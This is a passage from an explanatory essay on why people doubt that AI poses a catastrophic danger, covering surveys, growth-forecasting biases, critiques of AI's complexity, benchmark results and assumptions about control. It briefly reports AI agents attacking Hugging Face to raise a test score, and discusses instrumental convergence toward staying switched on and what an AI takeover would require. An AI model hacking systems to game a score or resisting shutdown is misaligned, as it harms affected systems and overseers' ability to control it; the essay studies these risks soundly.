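None of the reasons Rethink Priorities counted was about the companies' motives, so probably not many people were thinking mainly of this distrust in 2023. It is more common in arguments among people who follow AI closely. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 essay on an online forum, argues that AI's record of growth has made it hard to dismiss forecasts of powerful AI within the next few years or decades as speculation. In a reply, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that the growth in AI revenue also fits other explanations,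 such as an investment bubble or narrow products that make money without leading to AGI.

A seller's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount its claims and to look for evidence from people who don't profit, such as independent testers and academics. But the motive doesn't make the claims false, and it gives no reason to believe the opposite. The independent evidence doesn't settle the matter either, but company motives are a poor reason to ignore it.

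### Science fiction

Only 2.9% of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement mentioned science fiction. Some of them thought that worried people had got the idea from films. One wrote that a topic's popularity in fiction "does not mean it's likely to be reality".

The popularity of dangerous AI in fiction makes it neither likely nor unlikely. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Dangerous AI may still feel silly because it resembles a film, and people who fear looking silly may keep quiet about it.

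Fiction can also push people the other way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites evidence that popular series such as *Black Mirror*, which is mostly about technology going wrong, influence how the public discusses technology. Two polls may also reflect fiction's influence. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A couple of months later, Rethink Priorities used a more neutral description, and 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine hostile machines, though the two polls also offered different answer options. Nobody seems to have measured whether fiction leads more people to doubt the danger than to believe in it.

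### Danger that seems far away

According to construal level theory in social psychology, people picture distant events more vaguely than near ones. An event pictured vaguely is easier to ignore, so a disaster expected in 2060 should worry people less than the same disaster expected in 2030.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on AI in March 2024, with a survey of 2,440 American adults. They told three randomly chosen groups that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 respectively, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing work to AI, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim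 of imminent upheaval. The same article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this result. None of the dates changed people's support for retraining or a basic income.

The experiment was about jobs, and people might respond differently to forecasts of a takeover or a pandemic. But if the 2060 result holds up, distance in time is a weaker explanation than it first seems. A nearer date makes a danger more vivid but also makes the forecast harder to believe, and the two effects may cancel out.

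Extinction may be hard to picture at any date. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with day-to-day worry about it than expecting extinction was. The researchers suggested that losing a job is more concrete than the end of humanity, but also that "harm" might have covered more of people's worries.

Vagueness also explains calm better than it explains disbelief. A 30-year-old may fully accept that AI could be dangerous in 2060, when she will be 64, and still not worry much about it. Some of that calm is reasonable, because distant forecasts are less certain and there is more time to prepare.

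### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each period, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. Most people badly underestimate how large such a quantity will become.

In a classic 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people a series of yearly figures (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what the figure would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000, and 90% of participants guessed less than half of that.

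Wagenaar kept working on the problem with Han Timmers. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), they describe the error with a formula. If a series grows by a factor of *e*ᵇ at each step (*e* is about 2.72), people continue it as if the factor were α*e*^(βb). They found α to be 1 or slightly more, and β usually below 0.2. In the series above, *b* is 1, so the true factor is 2.72. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the imagined factor is *e*^0.2, or 1.22, and five more steps take 148 to only about 400. Giving people more numbers didn't help, but reversing the series did. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), about a quarter of participants handled falling series correctly.

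The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman later used the bias to explain why households underestimate the interest rate on a loan and the future value of their savings. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes their definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", and notes that researchers have found the bias even in people with advanced mathematical training. People also don't notice the bias in themselves. Participants in the experiment behind *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were, even though they had a financial incentive to do well.

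People misjudged exponential growth outside the laboratory during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports a study in which people tried to recall the number of cases on each of five days in March 2020. On average, they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

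Writers on AI often borrow these findings. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, suggests that AI may be another case of humanity failing to understand exponential growth, but it doesn't test anyone's beliefs. Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner tested people's beliefs in two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), participants tended to underestimate AI because of the bias. They also resisted unwelcome conclusions about AI, even when these followed from growth rates they had predicted themselves. Meikle attributes this to wishful thinking. He argues that most people don't want machines to be smarter than humans, so they decide it won't happen. The university's article doesn't report the size of these effects.

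Meikle illustrates the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times, which in the article comes to "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much, which suggests that even people explaining the mistake can easily make it.

Suppose an AI system can now handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After four months, the system can handle two-hour tasks. Someone who notices only this one-hour increase, and expects the same increase every four months, will forecast the figures in the last column.

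| Time from now | Length if it doubles every four months | Length if it grows by an hour every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 months | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 7 hours |
| 4 years | 4,096 hours | 13 hours |

After eight months, someone who expects the amount of work a system can do at a stretch to grow by steady additions is off by only an hour and has little reason to revise her forecast. After two years, the system can do more than a week and a half of full-time work at a stretch, when she expected less than a day's. After four years, it can do about two years' work.

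People in Wagenaar's experiments did worse than that. With β at 0.2, they would perceive six doublings as little more than one and forecast about 2.3 hours for two years from now. But Wagenaar used series of bare numbers, which may be a poor guide to how people think about AI. The error is also smaller when doubling is slower. If the length doubled every seven months, a figure that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses for past progress, it would reach about 11 hours after two years, while someone who added an hour every seven months would forecast 4.4 hours.

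In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants made smaller errors in judging exponential growth when told how quickly cases doubled than when given a growth rate. Much of the debate about time horizons already uses doubling times, so people who follow it closely may be less prone to the bias than the wider public.

#### What if the growth slows down?

Exponential trends in the real world usually flatten. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and AI could run short of money, electricity, data or ideas. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all processes studied as exponential have some limit. They suggest that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, may describe long-run growth better. The early part of such a curve looks almost the same as endless exponential growth, so past data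 can't show when growth will slow.

A doubter who expects AI progress to slow down is therefore not making Wagenaar's mistake, but the slowdown she expects has to be large enough. With growth of an hour every four months, as in the example, the first doubling takes four months, the second eight and the third sixteen, so progress would have to start slowing sharply at once. It might, but that is a specific forecast that needs evidence. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that this forecast is not a cautious default, though it accepts that technical obstacles or politics could break the trend.

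METR (2026) warns that the longer tasks in its measurements are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve working with others. A system with a time horizon of several months might therefore be unable to replace a person for that long. METR also sees a good argument that growth in time horizons will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AGI could do tasks of any length, but it has little data on when or how sharply that would happen.

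The bias is real, but it probably explains only part of the doubt. Americans who assumed that AI progresses linearly should expect superintelligence to be far off. Yet in the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, half of those who gave a date expected it within five years. Errors about growth rates don't explain why many Americans seem to expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it will kill them.

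### No agreed warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, thinks people expect no danger partly for social reasons. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they're afraid of looking foolish.

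A fire alarm fixes this, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky says the alarm "tells us that it's socially okay to react", in a passage that Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?* reproduces. AGI has no equivalent, because experts have never agreed on an event that would mean it was near. So he expects each person to see that everyone else is calm and stay calm too.

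*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes such an alarm from a "warning shot", which is an actual dangerous act, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. An alarm could be harmless. For example, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. At various times people proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was close, but few people treated it as an alarm when AI met these tests.

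Doubters can also use that history to argue that if AI can beat the world's best chess players and still be nowhere near AGI, then chess was a bad test and people were right to stay calm. In a discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* on the website MetaFilter, one commenter objected that AI had been ten years away since before the commenter was born. After enough false alarms, it is reasonable to ignore the next one, though this policy will eventually fail if the danger is real.

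Nobody has run the smoke experiment on beliefs about AI, and the available evidence doesn't fit Yudkowsky's account neatly. If people stayed calm because everyone else seemed calm, they should underestimate how many others are worried. But in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, people overestimated how many others thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. Some people may have hidden their own fears, as Yudkowsky would expect, but they didn't think they were alone in having them. His account may better explain why people who are already worried don't act.

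### Who doubts

The Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues is the best source on who the doubters are, and most of them are enthusiastic about AI. The sizes of its three groups and their answers suggest that about 63% of the Swedes who ruled out uncontrollable superintelligence were optimists, 22% were ambivalent (expecting both benefits and harm) and 15% were sceptics (expecting little of either).

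Fors Connolly and colleagues found that education had the strongest link with group membership. For people who had studied beyond secondary school, the odds of being an optimist rather than a sceptic (the chance of being an optimist divided by the chance of being a sceptic) were 2.56 times those of everyone else. Their odds of being an optimist rather than ambivalent were 1.69 times as high. The researchers suggest that less educated people may expect the benefits of AI to go to others, which would mean the difference is more about who gains from AI than about how it works.

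People who rated their own knowledge of AI as good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but their odds of being optimists rather than ambivalent were not clearly higher. Feeling well informed was associated with expecting AI to matter a great deal, but had little association with whether people expected harm. Among those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, people who felt better informed expected it slightly later. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that experts rated most possible AI developments as more probable than laypeople did, though they rated some as much less probable.

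The results for gender are mixed. In Sweden, men's odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic were 1.49 times women's, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found men more hopeful about AI. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, American women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but they were also more supportive of pausing AI research.

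Older Americans in the same poll were less likely to think that AI would cause extinction within 10 or 50 years. In Sweden, age had no clear overall link with the three groups, and among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, older people tended to expect it sooner. "In my lifetime" also covers fewer years for older people, so if a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old both expect dangerous AI in 2060, only the 25-year-old is likely to live to see it.

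## Do people who expect dangerous AI soon underestimate how complex intelligence is?

Many technically informed doubters think researchers understand too little about intelligence to tell how much work is left. Critics of AI have made versions of this argument since the 1960s. Recent results have seriously weakened the versions that held that nobody could build intelligence without first understanding it. The versions about physical skill, reliability and projects running late have held up better, but none of them justifies confidence that dangerous AI is more than a lifetime away.

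### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking the ambitions of AI researchers in 1965. He thought they kept treating each new program as a step towards human-level intelligence, with no reason to believe that more such steps would get them there. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

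A monkey that climbs a tree does get closer to the Moon, by perhaps 20 metres out of 384,000 kilometres. But it can't climb past the top of the tree, and more climbing won't produce a rocket. Chess was a bit like this. IBM's Deep Blue computer was built to search through chess moves and turned out to be of little use for anything else, though people had hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution.

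Exposing the fallacy removes one reason to expect powerful AI soon, but it doesn't give a reason to expect it late. For that, a doubter has to say what obstacles stand between early progress and powerful AI. Dreyfus's answer was common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects and people that nobody bothers to write down. He had a point. The "expert systems" of the 1980s failed largely because the experts who wrote their rules relied on common sense without noticing. Other difficulties he raised look weaker now. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm couldn't move fast enough to play ping-pong, and in 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm beat every beginner it played.

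If one method keeps getting past the obstacles that critics name, the path starts to look continuous. It didn't look that way for AI's first fifty years, because each method got stuck and researchers had to start again. Since about 2010, a single family of methods, deep learning (training large networks of simple units on a lot of data), has brought major advances in speech recognition, translation, Go and the prediction of protein shapes, and then in conversation and programming. Deep learning may still meet an obstacle it can't pass, but its run of progress is much longer than the ones Dreyfus was criticising.

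### The complexity brake

Ray Kurzweil expected machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045, an event he calls the singularity. He based this on exponential growth in technology. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes his claim that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disagreed in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that science doesn't advance exponentially, because the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake.

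AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists won't understand the brain well enough by 2045, because progress is irregular and the brake slows it.
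4. Copying won't work by then either, because a scan shows the brain's parts without showing how they behave.
5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and the brake applies there too.

For the fourth step, Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. That seems right, but aircraft designers did not need to simulate a bird to build machines that fly.

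AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, objected that Allen never measured anything. To conclude "not by 2045" from "progress is slow and there is far to go", a forecaster needs some idea of how slow progress is and how much remains.

A year before Allen, the neurologist Steven Novella made a similar point in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He imagined a technology in which each 1% improvement is ten times harder than the last. Suppose researchers' tools also double in power every year. They become ten times as powerful in about 3.3 years, so each new improvement takes about that long. The growth in difficulty cancels the growth in the tools' power, and progress is steady. Even when difficulty grows this fast, progress doesn't stop until the tools stop improving. A doubter therefore also has to argue either that a great many improvements are still needed or that the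 money and computing power will run out.

Novella's example of such a technology was speech recognition, whose accuracy was improving only slowly in 2010. Mitchell lists it among the major successes of deep learning in the following decade. Progress had been slow because the old method was hard to improve, and a new method made the remaining gains much easier.

### Kurzweil's answer from the genome

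Kurzweil replied to Allen that the brain's initial design can't be all that complex, because the instructions for growing it are short. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes about 800 million bytes, less than many films. Much of it is repetition. Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, with half of that devoted to the brain. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* gives his conversion of that half into a million lines of code. (In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe* his compressed total is 23 million bytes, so these are rough figures.)

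A genome of that size can't list the brain's connections. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so listing where each connection leads would take about 460 trillion bytes, more than half a million times what the genome holds. The genome must contain general rules for growing a brain that then learns, and Kurzweil thought engineers could find rules of a similar size.

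The biologist PZ Myers, who wrote the attack that Gizmodo published, called the premise "utterly false". He argued that the genome contains molecular tools, and that the brain's design emerges only as cells interact during development, in ways that biologists barely understand. Novella agreed, noting that the visual system needs light and the language areas need language to develop properly, so experience helps build the brain rather than just filling a finished one. He also rejected Kurzweil's claim that the brain is mostly a few modules repeated billions of times, because each copy connects to the rest of the brain differently.

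Myers and Novella show that the genome is a poor guide to how hard it would be to copy a brain. Their arguments are weaker against the narrower claim that the brain's starting design has a limited size. Experience adds a lot of information to a brain, but training data does the same for an AI system.

A bigger weakness is that short instructions can be very hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible programs of that length. The size of the genome limits how long the program needs to be, but not how long people will take to find it.

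### Can people build what they don't understand?

Allen and Greaves thought nobody could write the software for human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Cannon (2011) disputed this in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointing out that people can scan, model and simulate systems they do not understand.

Nobody has yet built a human-level mind by scanning a brain, but AI companies now build systems they don't understand in another way. Engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers in a network until its predictions improve. They don't design the abilities that result, and they can explain only some of them. (A system that nobody fully understands may also be harder to control.)

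The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that AI had always advanced in this way. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers first tried to build in their own knowledge, and each time general methods of search and learning that used more computing power did better. Sutton agrees with Allen that minds are enormously complex, but he takes this as a reason to stop trying to write their contents by hand. If he's right, the complexity brake could slow brain science for a century without slowing AI much.

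Sutton doesn't say in his essay which learning method will ultimately succeed, though. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considers large language models a dead end. These models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word in human writing, but Sutton thinks a machine has to learn from its own experience.

Evolution also produced intelligence without understanding anything, so understanding isn't strictly necessary. But this is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Evolution took billions of years, and any species able to ask how hard intelligence is to produce must have evolved it, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion.

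### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that AI researchers keep making overconfident predictions because of four mistaken assumptions. One, which Dreyfus also criticised, is that progress on narrow tasks leads continuously to general intelligence. Another is that tasks people find easy must be easy for machines.

She also warns that names can mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers labelled parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the labels. He suggested calling the main part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Mitchell makes the same criticism of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. By 2021 machines had beaten human scores on a test called the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and news outlets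 reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell replied that such tests cover only a narrow version of the skill they are named after. Machines can also pass many of them by learning shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that lead to the right answer without the skill being tested.

The last assumption Mitchell disputes is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that human abstract thought depends on the body and the emotions, and uses it to argue against Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine that consumes the Earth's resources to make paperclips. She doubts that anything could be so intelligent and have so little common sense.

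Her evidence is about humans, however, and may tell us little about AI. Systems with no body now solve research-level mathematics problems, so at least some abstract thought doesn't require one. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score were also skilled at hacking. Their behavior was far less extreme than that of the hypothetical AI that sacrifices everything to make paperclips, but it does show that an AI can be skilled without much grasp of what people want.

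Part of Mitchell's argument about the second fallacy she describes is now out of date. In 2021 she gave three examples of things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines: making sense of what they see, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded pavement. ChatGPT came out the following year, and conversation is now one of the things AI does best. She did, however, call it a matter of debate whether more data and bigger networks would produce understanding.

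### Moravec's paradox

The idea behind that fallacy comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He thought this was because seeing and moving had evolved over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is recent and thin. People don't notice how hard seeing and moving are because they are so good at them.

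The robotics company Physical Intelligence adds that nobody can explain a physical skill to a machine. An Olympic swimmer's instructions give a student only a starting point, and a robot that doesn't know how to hold a pencil can't even use the instructions.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he says that testing it would mean taking a sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. But the result would depend on the sample. The paradox would disappear if most of the tasks were easy for both, like adding 2 and 3, or hard for both, like predicting next year's share prices. Narayanan is himself skeptical of short timelines. Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) quotes him as saying that much of his writing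 rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. Even so, he thinks simple rules about which tasks are hard for AI have led some people to alarm and others to false comfort.

The false comfort matters more here. If Moravec was right, AI will be better at reasoning than at plumbing for a long time. Hacking is nearly all reasoning, as is much of planning a biological attack, though someone still has to do the laboratory work. The paradox therefore gives doubters some reason for comfort about robots, but much less about people who misuse AI.

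### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, is the best-known proponent of the complexity argument today. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI, because he thinks large language models are a dead end. In a talk in Paris in September 2026, he said they were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His alternative, JEPA, builds an internal representation of its surroundings and tries to predict how they will change.

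LeCun supports this with a calculation reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 60 trillion bytes at around 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, which comes to about 115 trillion bytes (the article says nearly 100 trillion). So the child has seen more data than the model has read, even though a person would need more than 100,000 years of non-stop reading to get through the model's text.

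The comparison shows how much information text leaves out, but bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of those 115 trillion bytes are repeats. Children born blind miss nearly all of them and still grow up with normal intelligence. Many leading models now also train on images.

LeCun argues that language models are a dead end, and Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is also unworried about extinction. To get from the first view to the second, he needs two more claims. One is that no other method will succeed soon. This is an awkward claim for him to make, because he has started a company to build another method, and human-level AI will come sooner if that method, JEPA, works. The other is that an AI system must be intelligent in a human-like way to do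 great harm, or else that people will be able to control one that is.

The psychologist Gary Marcus shares much of LeCun's technical view. He has argued for years that deep learning breaks down on cases unlike its training data and needs explicit rules and symbols alongside it. Mitchell cites his example of charades, which takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Expansión reported in September 2026 that he disputed claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. But Marcus also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he has long worried about what people will do with powerful but unreliable tools. He and LeCun both have a low opinion of language models, but only Marcus is alarmed, so doubts about language models don't by themselves settle whether AI is dangerous.

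### Why projects run late

Even a doubter with no theory of intelligence can point out that difficult projects usually run late. People tend to believe their own project will go to plan even when they know that most similar projects haven't, which psychologists call the planning fallacy.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their best-estimate date. The students also gave a date for the case where everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met that date. The true delay was longer, because the average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

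In later experiments, Buehler and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud. Participants mostly imagined how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar work had taken before. When the researchers told people to connect past experience to their prediction, the bias went away.

AI laboratories seem likely to make this mistake when they predict their own progress. Jarrett reports on a later study by Buehler's team suggesting that groups may be even more prone to it than individuals. If the students' ratio carried over to AI, which nobody has shown, a laboratory's "five years" would mean about eight, still within the lifetime of most people now alive.

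In the same study, people who predicted when somebody else would finish tended to guess too late. This is awkward for doubters, because most of them are watching other people build AI. The students' own predictions were also informative despite the bias, since those who expected to take longer usually did (correlation 0.77).

### Ten steps that each look likely

A forecast can be too early because it overlooks some of the steps required, even if it judges each of the others carefully. Suppose some kind of dangerous AI needs ten separate advances, and each has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. If they are independent, the chance of getting all ten by then is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A forecaster who noticed only five of the advances would estimate about 59%.

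The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats AI advances as independent, when the same money, computers and researchers drive all of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the field stays well funded and keeps finding good ideas, and that each advance then has a 99% chance of happening. In the other 20% of cases, each has only a 54% chance. Each advance still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now about 72%, about twice as high as before.

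There may also be more than one route to dangerous AI. If two independent routes each have a 35% chance of working, there is a 58% chance that at least one works. The probability also depends on the date. If ten advances are needed and each independently has a 99% chance of arriving by 2070, there is a 90% chance that all ten arrive by then. Someone who doubts that dangerous AI will arrive in their lifetime must therefore believe that at least some of the advances will remain unlikely for decades.

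Splitting a forecast into stages can make it artificially low. Someone who breaks an event into 20 stages and gives each a 90% chance arrives at 12% overall. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any stage 99%, and they forget that if the first nine stages have succeeded, the tenth is usually more likely than it seemed at the start.

Splitting a task into parts does seem to help with ordinary jobs. Colby College describes a 2008 study in which Forsyth and Burt found that people planned more realistically when they estimated each part separately and added up the times. But those people knew what the parts were, and nobody has a reliable list of the advances that AI still needs. The ten-step calculation is therefore a bad way to work out a late date, though it is a good reason to distrust a confident early one.

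### Tests that AI was supposed to fail

Doubters have often cited particular tests as evidence that AI lacks real understanding. The ARC-AGI series is the fairest of these, because the researcher François Chollet designed it to prevent the shortcuts Mitchell describes. It uses unfamiliar puzzles that most people can solve but a machine can't answer by remembering similar ones. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of research-level mathematics problems.

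| Test | Best AI score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 77.1% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-2 score is for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two later scores are for GPT-6 Astra. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports the FrontierMath result, which Astra achieved on a corrected version of the problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. For that run, Astra used software that OpenAI designed to help it manage what it had learned during a game, so the foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models.

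The mathematics result is weaker evidence against the doubters than it looks. Moravec expected machines to be good at formal reasoning, and LeCun can accept a perfect score without changing his mind about how AI handles the physical world. The ARC results are stronger evidence, because learning an unfamiliar game by trial and error is close to what critics said these systems couldn't do.

A doubter can correctly answer that companies train on similar puzzles, and that Chollet's team has always managed to design a new test that people find easy and AI fails. This is evidence that AI still lacks something. But the tests are lasting less time. The first ARC test appeared in 2019, and AI took about five years to reach 75% on it. ARC-AGI-2 lasted less than one year, and AI got most of the way through ARC-AGI-3 in six months.

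### Which versions survive?

AI is still much weaker when it has to be reliable. METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos succeeded half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about three hours. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully.

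Robots are further behind. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still go wrong in real use. Moravec's paradox therefore still roughly describes physical work, whether or not it holds as a general law.

Open-ended research is the hardest case to judge. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample. Mathematicians have had more success with AI, probably because a proof is easier to check than a research idea. If it is hard to train AI to judge what is worth studying, a complexity brake could still slow any intelligence explosion, since machines would need that judgment to improve themselves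 without human help.

The claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it has held up worst. Engineers have built systems that do research-level mathematics without any agreed theory of how people do it, though the claim may still be true of whatever abilities are missing. Dreyfus's point about first steps is still logically sound, but it has less force against a method that has already passed so many obstacles.

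The weaknesses that remain in AI systems matter more for a takeover than for misuse, where a human attacker can make up for them. An AI system acting against human wishes would need to carry out long plans reliably, and it would need either capable robots or people willing to do its physical work. Someone who expects those weaknesses to last can reasonably expect a takeover later than the boldest forecasts suggest.

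## Do people who doubt the danger underestimate how hard AI is to control?

Doubters who accuse others of underestimating intelligence can themselves underestimate how hard AI is to control. Many assume that a machine does what people tell it, that people can always switch it off, or that a system is safe once it has passed its tests. These assumptions work for household appliances but are too simple for AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, as several companies found in 2026. But none of that year's failures came close to causing mass harm, and doubters who drop all three assumptions can still have decent reasons to expect people to stay in control.

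Some specialists share these assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Of these, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 37% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own. Experts who held one of these views tended to hold the other, and to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe.

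The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things as a means to them, such as staying switched on. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Not knowing the arguments may keep people calm, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them. Only a tenth of the experts invited took part. The most worried also knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning, so a doubter could accuse them of ignorance too.

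### A machine does what people tell it

Ordinary software follows its instructions exactly, which is reassuring only if the instructions cover everything the user cares about. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any outcome its owner specifies, by any physically possible route. It doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photo of the mother and sets it to get her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body far from the building, which meets the owner's specification.

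The owner could add a rule against explosions, but the mother might then fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. A rule that she must survive would still allow terrible burns. A rule against burns wouldn't settle whether the family dog, or a stranger, may die to save her. Each rule prevents one bad outcome but still allows others, because the owner's real aim depends on nearly everything the owner values. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

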